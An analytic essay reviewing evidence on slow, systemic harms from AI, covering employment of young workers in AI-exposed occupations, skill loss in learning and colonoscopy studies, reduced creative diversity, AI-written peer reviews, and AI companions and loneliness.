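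Engineers who study accidents have long argued that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to criticize AI safety. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy. The paper argues that benchmark scores for safety, fairness or alignment describe a component, while safety depends on how the model, its users, their employers and the rules they work under affect one another. On this view, an accident can happen even though every part does exactly what its designers specified.

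One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military aircraft. But that record was poor evidence about the MAX, whose version had important differences that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a healthcare model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of patients' past care as a measure of how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients in the US than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A test of how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

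The systems view explains why passing component tests is necessary but not enough. It is less helpful for finding slow harms. The method begins by defining the losses that engineers want to prevent, and most of its famous cases, such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle *Challenger*, are disasters that investigators could date and reconstruct. A gradual fall in people's ability to check a machine's work would give investigators no single event to examine. A company may also treat safety as everyone's job and neglect its own responsibilities. Kroll and colleagues criticise current safety methods for shifting responsibility onto frontline developers and users.

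### Is any of this special to AI?

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for old safety lessons to apply. A sceptic could go further and say that these mechanisms describe any widely used technology. Public health officials routinely deal with small effects on millions of people. Fleets that overfish have the same incentives as companies that refuse to watermark. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that their concern extends beyond algorithms to any highly correlated evaluations, and employers used standardised tests long before they used AI.

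The sceptic is mostly right about the mechanisms, but AI may make some of them stronger. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics records with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by different companies looked independent in that experiment, while the pymetrics rejections tended to fall on the same people. The comparison is imperfect because the jobs differed and some of the 108 companies probably used algorithms too. The comparison also suggests that the cause is reliance on one supplier, which could happen with a paper test too.

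The results from Kim and colleagues are more specific to AI. Competition between suppliers normally gives buyers some protection against a shared fault, but less if the best models from rival companies make the same mistakes. General-purpose models also have more uses than earlier tools. A flawed personality test might keep someone from getting a job, whereas one language model could misjudge the same person's job application, loan request and exam answers.

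AI also makes some of these harms easier to detect. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its hiring models, which would be impossible with 495 human recruiters. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, so none was shut out entirely. Kim and colleagues note that the data for measuring shared errors already exist, because leaderboards test many models on the same questions. Before release, a developer could compare its model's errors with those of other models and check whether its filters make more errors on some dialects. It could not use a similar test to predict what will happen to translators' pay once their clients have the model.

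## Is AI harming work and wages?

To measure how AI models affect jobs and pay, economists need employment records from before and after the models became available. By autumn 2026 they had almost four years of records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, far more than Hazra and colleagues had when they chose work as their leading example of a neglected harm.

### The evidence behind the original argument

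Hazra and colleagues take their main figures from a 2024 study by Demirci and colleagues, who tracked online freelance job posts before and after new AI tools appeared. After ChatGPT's release, weekly posts for writing and coding fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work. After image generators were released, posts for image creation fell by 17%.

The 21% is a fall relative to job posts for manual work, although Hazra and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a plain fall in the number of posts. If posts for manual work were growing, posts for writing and coding could have fallen by less. An effect should also show up first in freelancing, because a client can stop ordering blog posts overnight without dismissing anyone. We can't tell from the figures whether the freelancers found other work.

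Their other evidence on jobs is mostly indirect. They cite a trial in which programmers worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, research on nurses' fears of losing their jobs, and an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19% of American workers. None of these measures job losses, and neither does a software company's announcement to investors and customers that it planned to hire no engineers in 2025.

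In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool in a materials laboratory mainly helped the best scientists, while others wasted effort on its false leads. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Hazra and colleagues still cited it in the version of their paper dated 11 July to argue that AI's benefits to science may go mostly to leading researchers. That claim now needs other support, but their case about jobs doesn't depend on the study.

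### Fewer openings for the young

Much better data on employees now exist. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up.

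Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

A year earlier, the same calculation gave 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

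Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones.

Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over. They found no such fall in occupations where people mainly work with the model. This difference is some of their best evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

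Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that growth in programming jobs slowed sharply after the release, and that troubles in the industries employing programmers did not explain the slowdown. The growth rate nearly halved, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*, but the number of programmers was still rising.

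Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve banks agree that layoffs are not the main problem, but they disagree about who is finding it harder to get work. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI because unemployed people take longer to find a job. The Dallas Fed attributes the fall in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as a new graduate might. These are different groups, and both could be having a harder time.

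There is much less evidence that AI has reduced pay. In the payroll data, base salaries changed similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries. Employers rarely cut salaries and often adjust them slowly, so weaker demand for workers could reduce hiring well before it reduced pay.

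### Studies that find little or no effect

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including law, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, and compared changes in both since ChatGPT's release between chatbot users and non-users. The average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction.

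Humlum and Vestergaard found falling employment among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs more than other workplaces had. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect the largest cuts at the firms using it most actively.

That is a serious objection to an AI explanation, but it has two limits. The records stop at the end of 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since then. The comparison would also miss any harm that affected both groups of firms. For instance, an accountancy firm that doesn't use chatbots might hire fewer juniors because its clients have started using chatbots for simple work.

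Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied US unemployment among recent college graduates in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment, and still found no significant increase.

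Other researchers have reported similar results. A Yale analysis from October found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *All Quiet on the AI Front*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that workers exposed to AI were no more likely than others to leave the labour force or change occupation. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but it did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

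Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study, because employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising. If a graduate who hoped to be a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, programming has one fewer young worker, but the graduate isn't unemployed. The graduate may still be worse off. The surveys also contain few young people in any one occupation, so they could miss a moderate effect.

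### Interest rates, the pandemic and other suspects

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates explain the fall in junior employment better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests on data that others can check. The Federal Reserve began raising rates steeply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In a set of 238 million online job adverts, vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply.

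They also point out that the first months of decline came too early for AI to explain them. Almost half the fall in employment among the young software engineers and customer service workers in the original payroll study had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT was unreliable and had been out for only about half a year, so few companies could have reorganised their work around it by then. OpenAI did not launch a version for large businesses until August 2023.

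Measuring employment in a narrow age band can also exaggerate the damage from a general hiring freeze. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If nobody is hired or dismissed for a year, everyone gets a year older and there are no 22-year-olds. The 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter, while the older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. Firms would appear to have singled out young workers, although they treated every age alike.

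These explanations account well for how the decline started, but less convincingly for why it continued for more than three years, as interest rates first stabilised and then fell. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the payroll researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect employment overall but doubt that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only from 17.9% to 17.8%. Their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Tucker, using another method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

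The end of the hiring boom that followed the start of the pandemic is another possible explanation for the fall in young people's employment. Office jobs suffered less than others in 2020, so employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, which was roughly complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal can't explain that part of the fall.

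But some of the weakness in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT. Nemecek, writing for an American innovation-policy organisation, describes an analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. It found that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were already less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and took longer to find them.

Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate from 18% to 9%. The lower figure is better if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the higher figure is closer to the truth.

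Remote work could also have made juniors less attractive to employers, since they are harder to train remotely. Adjusting for remote work shrinks the payroll gap only slightly. But other researchers using LinkedIn-style profiles found that remote work accounted for much more, and Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026.

ADP's clients may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but only about 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The results were similar for professional, information and financial services, and differed mostly for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference, but the 19% still can't be assumed to hold for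 the whole country.

Finally, firms have been hiring few people of any kind. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in a speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, that job creation had been close to zero over the previous year. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), at the Richmond Fed, estimate in *Aggregate or Structural* that workers with little exposure to AI account for about half the fall in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

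### Labour's share and productivity

People debating AI's effect on workers often cite the share of US gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026).

A fall in labour's share of national income would fit Hazra and colleagues' prediction that owners of capital will collect most of the gains from AI, but the share can also fall while workers get richer. If total pay rises by 4% and total income by 6%, a share of 50% falls to about 49%. The rest of national income includes profits, rents and an allowance for equipment wearing out. A boom in building data centres can raise all of these without any firm replacing a worker. Market power and the decline of unions could also lower labour's share, and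 economists were debating such causes long before generative AI. Since base pay in jobs exposed to AI has hardly diverged from pay elsewhere, lower salaries in those jobs are unlikely to explain much of any fall.

US productivity data offer little support for the idea that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. In businesses outside farming, it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity release of November 2026. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

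This figure can't isolate AI's effect either. Productivity also changes with the business cycle and the mix of industries, and the time staff spend learning a new technology can offset its early gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived. Those gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from cutting costs. In July, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) also saw only limited signs of broad change in output and employment.

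### Will new work appear in time?

Many economists expect markets to adapt. David Autor has argued that automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and that cheaper output can increase demand for labour. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how machines displace people from existing tasks while technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. Employment rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

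Suppose, for example, that a software program takes 1,000 hours to write and AI reduces that to 600. If customers order the same number of programs, total hours of work fall by 40%. If lower prices lead them to order two-thirds more, total hours stay the same, and any further increase creates jobs. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that earlier gains in software productivity raised demand enough to create more developer jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, regard programming as a good test because AI's abilities are more advanced there than in any other profession. Crane and Soto's finding that programming jobs are still growing supports Narayanan and Kapoor so far, though the slowdown suggests that demand is not rising fast enough to keep job growth at its old pace.

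In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output. Where employers actively promoted AI, the figure was about 17%. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average, and they may have been more ambitious to begin with.

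Hazra and colleagues reply that this time automation is faster and covers more kinds of work. People need time to retrain, and new industries may arrive too late for someone who lost a job at 50. Displaced workers may also have fewer other jobs to move into. A clerk replaced by a computer could once take another office job, but a single general-purpose model may now be learning both jobs.

The historical record can't settle this, since an economy can recover fully while the people first displaced never do. The two views do make different predictions about what economists should see over the next few years:

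| What to watch | If markets are adapting | If AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs | The gap stops growing, then narrows | The gap keeps growing |
| Layoffs in exposed jobs | No higher than elsewhere | Rise above those elsewhere |
| Pay after a change of occupation | Recovers or improves | Stays lower |
| Firms that adopt AI heavily | Hire as many juniors as other firms, or more | Hire fewer juniors than other firms |

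The evidence in the first row currently supports the pessimists, and the evidence in the second mostly supports the optimists, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. The Danish results support the optimists on the third and fourth rows, but they only cover the period up to 2024. Repeating the Danish study with 2026 records would probably do more to settle the argument than another year of national averages.

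A fall in employment among people in their late twenties would be harder to interpret. It could mean that AI had begun to replace more experienced staff, or only that the small groups hired since 2022 had reached that age.

### How large, how fast and for whom?

The payroll data give a rough upper limit on job losses so far. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25. Employment in that age group has since grown 21 percentage points less in those occupations than in the rest, a gap equal to about 12% of the age group's jobs. Because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the gap is less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. AI probably caused only part of it, and some of the missing workers have found jobs in other occupations.

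A loss of that size would be easy to miss in national statistics but serious for the people affected. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew, so jobs in less exposed occupations have not fully made up for the loss. The gap has widened by about four percentage points in a year, a steady change that is slower than the sudden collapse some executives have predicted.

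Young women have seen steeper falls than young men, partly because more of them work in exposed occupations. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extends to workers up to age 30, so experience may give less protection to people without degrees. Older workers have mostly kept their jobs, but losing one has become more costly. A second Richmond Fed paper, *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), found the largest drop in job-finding among people with stable work histories.

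The latest reports from employers suggest that the effect may be spreading. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an October survey of local conditions by the Federal Reserve, which found that AI was beginning to reduce jobs in five of its 12 districts. Such surveys collect accounts from businesses and don't count jobs, so they are an early warning at most. In November the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force on AI and the economy (*Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates*, EconoTimes, 2026). The task force has not yet settled whether workers, consumers or owners of capital will gain most.

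Hazra and colleagues' first evidence is about freelance writers, programmers and illustrators. These workers have had perhaps the clearest early losses, but they are largely missing from the statistics. ADP's records cover employees, and the main payroll figures include only those who work full time. An illustrator who gets half as many commissions as in 2022 hasn't been laid off and may not count as unemployed.

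## Is AI weakening skills, knowledge and institutions?

Nobody records what people can do without help, how varied their ideas are or how much they rely on one another in the way that payroll firms can count young programmers every month. Researchers have to measure these things themselves, usually in studies that last from a few minutes to a few weeks. The evidence of harm is strongest for skills, because several randomised trials tested people after taking AI away. It is weaker for shared knowledge, the ideas and findings that a society draws on together, and weakest for relationships and institutions, where most studies show only that AI use and some problem occur together.

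### Learning less with AI

Hazra and colleagues base their claim about learning partly on an experiment at a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided about 50 maths classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, into three groups. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic and the pupils then practised. One group had only books and notes. Another also had a standard chatbot running on GPT-4, and the third had a tutoring version of it. Teachers had given the tutoring version the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam on very similar problems without help.

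The standard chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. But in the exam, pupils who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, or about 27 out of 100 instead of 32. Pupils who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the book group, so its safeguards prevented the loss, but their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

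Pupils who had used the standard chatbot did not think they had learned less, although they had. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version of the study, reports that the chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but concludes that copying did more damage than the chatbot's mistakes.

The exam came straight after the practice, so it can't show what the pupils knew a month later. The pupils had also failed to learn something, which the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls "never-skilling" to distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of a skill someone already had. A doctor who is out of practice may recover a skill quickly, which isn't possible for someone who never learned it.

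Adults show a similar pattern. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, some people with a GPT-5 assistant and others without. Everyone then tried three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant got 71% of these right, compared with 77% in the other group. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants got 65% right. Those who had asked for hints got 76%.

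Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less from the start, although their pretest scores were similar. The researchers also removed the assistant without warning and paid everyone the same however many problems they solved, so participants who stopped trying had not necessarily become worse at fractions.

In the best-known trial with professionals, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations avoided the loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI model's work.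 However, the sample was small and the quiz followed immediately.

A much larger trial involved almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were learning data science. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the consultants did better work with AI but were less able to answer technical questions about the new skills. They were also more confident in the AI's abilities and worse at spotting its limits.

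### What remains weeks later

Two trials tested students after a longer delay and reached opposite results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

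In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui found that students who studied with ChatGPT retained less. He gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a talk and randomly assigned half to study with ChatGPT. In a surprise test about 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others scored 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI.

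Study time may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, so AI couldn't shorten the work. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the rest. When he adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to about 6.5. AI could therefore help students learn more per hour while encouraging them to study for fewer hours. Barcaui's experiment is weaker, but its conditions are closer to ordinary homework.

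How students used AI also mattered. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of AI users mainly worked with the model, for example by asking it to explain concepts. Only 9% mainly had it do the work for them, and their advantage was gone a week later. These students, too, chose how to use AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Results from workplaces are similarly mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. If that result holds more widely, less experienced workers may gain least. But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with less education kept part of their improvement on questions they answered without AI, and nobody did worse for having used it. *When AI Builds Skill, and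 When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees also retained what they had learned with AI.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a statistical range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.

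The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms, including that the patients differed between the periods in ways that affect how many growths a doctor will find. Another is that neither the number of growths found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

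A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
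| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change from the starting level was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, and suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had come to rely on the system but had not lost the ability to work without it. But hospitals rarely withdraw such a system for good, so a patient whose appointment fell on a day when it wasn't working would still be worse off.

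The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, its statistical range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

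Training with AI might even improve skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with computer-aided detection later performed better colonoscopies. However, the study compared only six doctors, using past records.

The clearest example of lasting loss is a 2018 study, described by Lenharo, of accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered one group of workers, but ten years is much closer to the timescale that worries critics than a 15-minute experiment.

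Claims that AI erodes critical thinking rest mainly on surveys. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals, who gave more than 900 examples of using AI at work. Those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same among 299 science and engineering students. Neither survey measured anyone's ability to think, despite the headline about the workers. People who dislike effort may also use AI the most, and it can be sensible to check less when a tool is reliable and the stakes are low.

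These studies make it likely that people who let AI do the work learn less from it. The larger claim that whole professions are losing abilities they once had still rests mostly on argument. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the recent experiments don't by themselves establish a durable loss of skill.

### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the weakest writers improved most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more similar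 to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

AI can raise the average quality of work while reducing its variety. Suppose 100 people each write a story. Working alone, they invent 100 different plots, with an average rating of 5 out of 10 and one brilliant story that earns a 9. An AI model then offers each of them one of the same ten plots, all worth 7. If everyone accepts, the average rises to 7, but only ten plots remain and the brilliant story is never written. This helps a teacher who has to read all 100 stories but hurts an editor looking for a single outstanding one. Employers who share a hiring algorithm can similarly miss an unusual candidate.

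The experiment had no group that received ideas from a person. The writers' work might also have become more similar if they had all consulted the same friend, so the cause could be the shared source rather than AI itself. The writers also couldn't discuss the ideas with the model or ask for stranger ones, as people ordinarily can.

How much AI reduces variety in writing seems to depend on the type of model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Only the version trained to follow instructions made the essays significantly more alike. The sameness came mainly from the model's text, while the words people contributed themselves stayed as varied as before. This suggests developers can affect how much variety is lost, though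 both models are now very old.

Contractor and Reyes found that essays students wrote with AI were no more alike than those written without it, and graders rated them about a third of a standard deviation higher. Most of these students asked the model to explain the topic, and only 29% of those with access asked it to draft text. People who use AI to understand a subject may keep their own way of writing about it.

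AI can reduce variety, but it doesn't always. The experiments involve short pieces written in one sitting, so they can't show whether a society that uses AI every day ends up with fewer kinds of novel, business or scientific theory.

### Peer review and scientific publishing

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, which is one of the main ways science filters out mistakes. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models wrote or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to respond to authors' replies.

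The practice has since grown. In November 2025, *Nature* reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* that software had classed 21% of about 76,000 reviews for a leading machine learning conference as entirely AI-written. The estimate came from Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software. AI researchers are also probably quicker than biologists or historians to use chatbots to write their reviews.

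An AI-written peer review may be better than one written by a tired reviewer, and a model can turn rough notes into clear advice. But there is some evidence that AI use affects which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) compared similar papers submitted to one conference and found that those near the borderline were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if one of their reviewers had used AI. The researchers had to infer who had used it and could not assign reviewers at random, so hidden differences between the papers may explain part of the gap.

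Scientific publishing is perhaps the best documented case of an institution under strain from AI. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied papers on three large websites where scientists post work before peer review. Researchers who appeared to use language models posted at least a third more papers than similar researchers who didn't. Each extra paper submitted to a journal or conference adds to reviewers' work and to the temptation to let AI do it.

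Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing had stopped being a useful sign of quality. More complex prose tended to go with better work in papers written without AI, but the relationship reversed in papers written with it. Editors who used clumsy writing as a reason to look harder at a paper have therefore lost a quick, rough test.

The same study found that language models reduced the disadvantage of scientists who aren't native English speakers. It also found that scientists who used the models cited a wider range of earlier work, which counts against the fear that AI narrows what researchers read. Some scientists may have started using AI because they already had more papers to write, in which case AI caused less of the increase than the figures suggest.

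Schools have a similar problem, because teachers use essays to judge what students understand. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had AI do the work handed in highly rated essays, but when they wrote without AI a week later, they did no better than students who had never had access to it. A teacher who saw only the first essay would have misjudged them. FutureEd describes growing evidence that students are letting AI do the thinking, but adds that researchers have not yet settled how common this is or how much it harms learning.

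A more dramatic example is that lawyers keep citing cases invented by chatbots. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions involving such citations. But a judge can identify the false citation and fine the lawyer responsible, whereas an editor who receives twice as many submissions may have nobody to blame. Each court incident is therefore better described as an accident or misuse than as a systemic harm.

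There is good evidence for the extra workload and the loss of useful signals, but it is much less clear that institutions now do their jobs worse. None of these studies shows that journals accept more false findings than before, or that degrees have become less reliable for employers.

### AI friends and loneliness

A 2026 Gallup study surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

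This link doesn't show that AI friends make people lonely, because a single survey can't show which came first. Lonely people have more reason to look for company from a chatbot, and a third factor, such as an illness or a move to a new town, could cause both. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI had not replaced human friends for most of them.

In the largest randomised trial of chatbot use and loneliness, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial, like the Gallup survey, can't establish that longer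 use caused these differences. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that talking with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. The relief recurred over a week of daily use, but this doesn't show whether relying on a chatbot for much longer is good for people.

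Surveys of heavier users have mixed results. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of almost 600 Americans who used AI friendship apps. Lonelier users reported more signs of addiction, but a closer relationship with the AI was associated with greater well-being. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that nobody yet has good data on how common AI addiction is.

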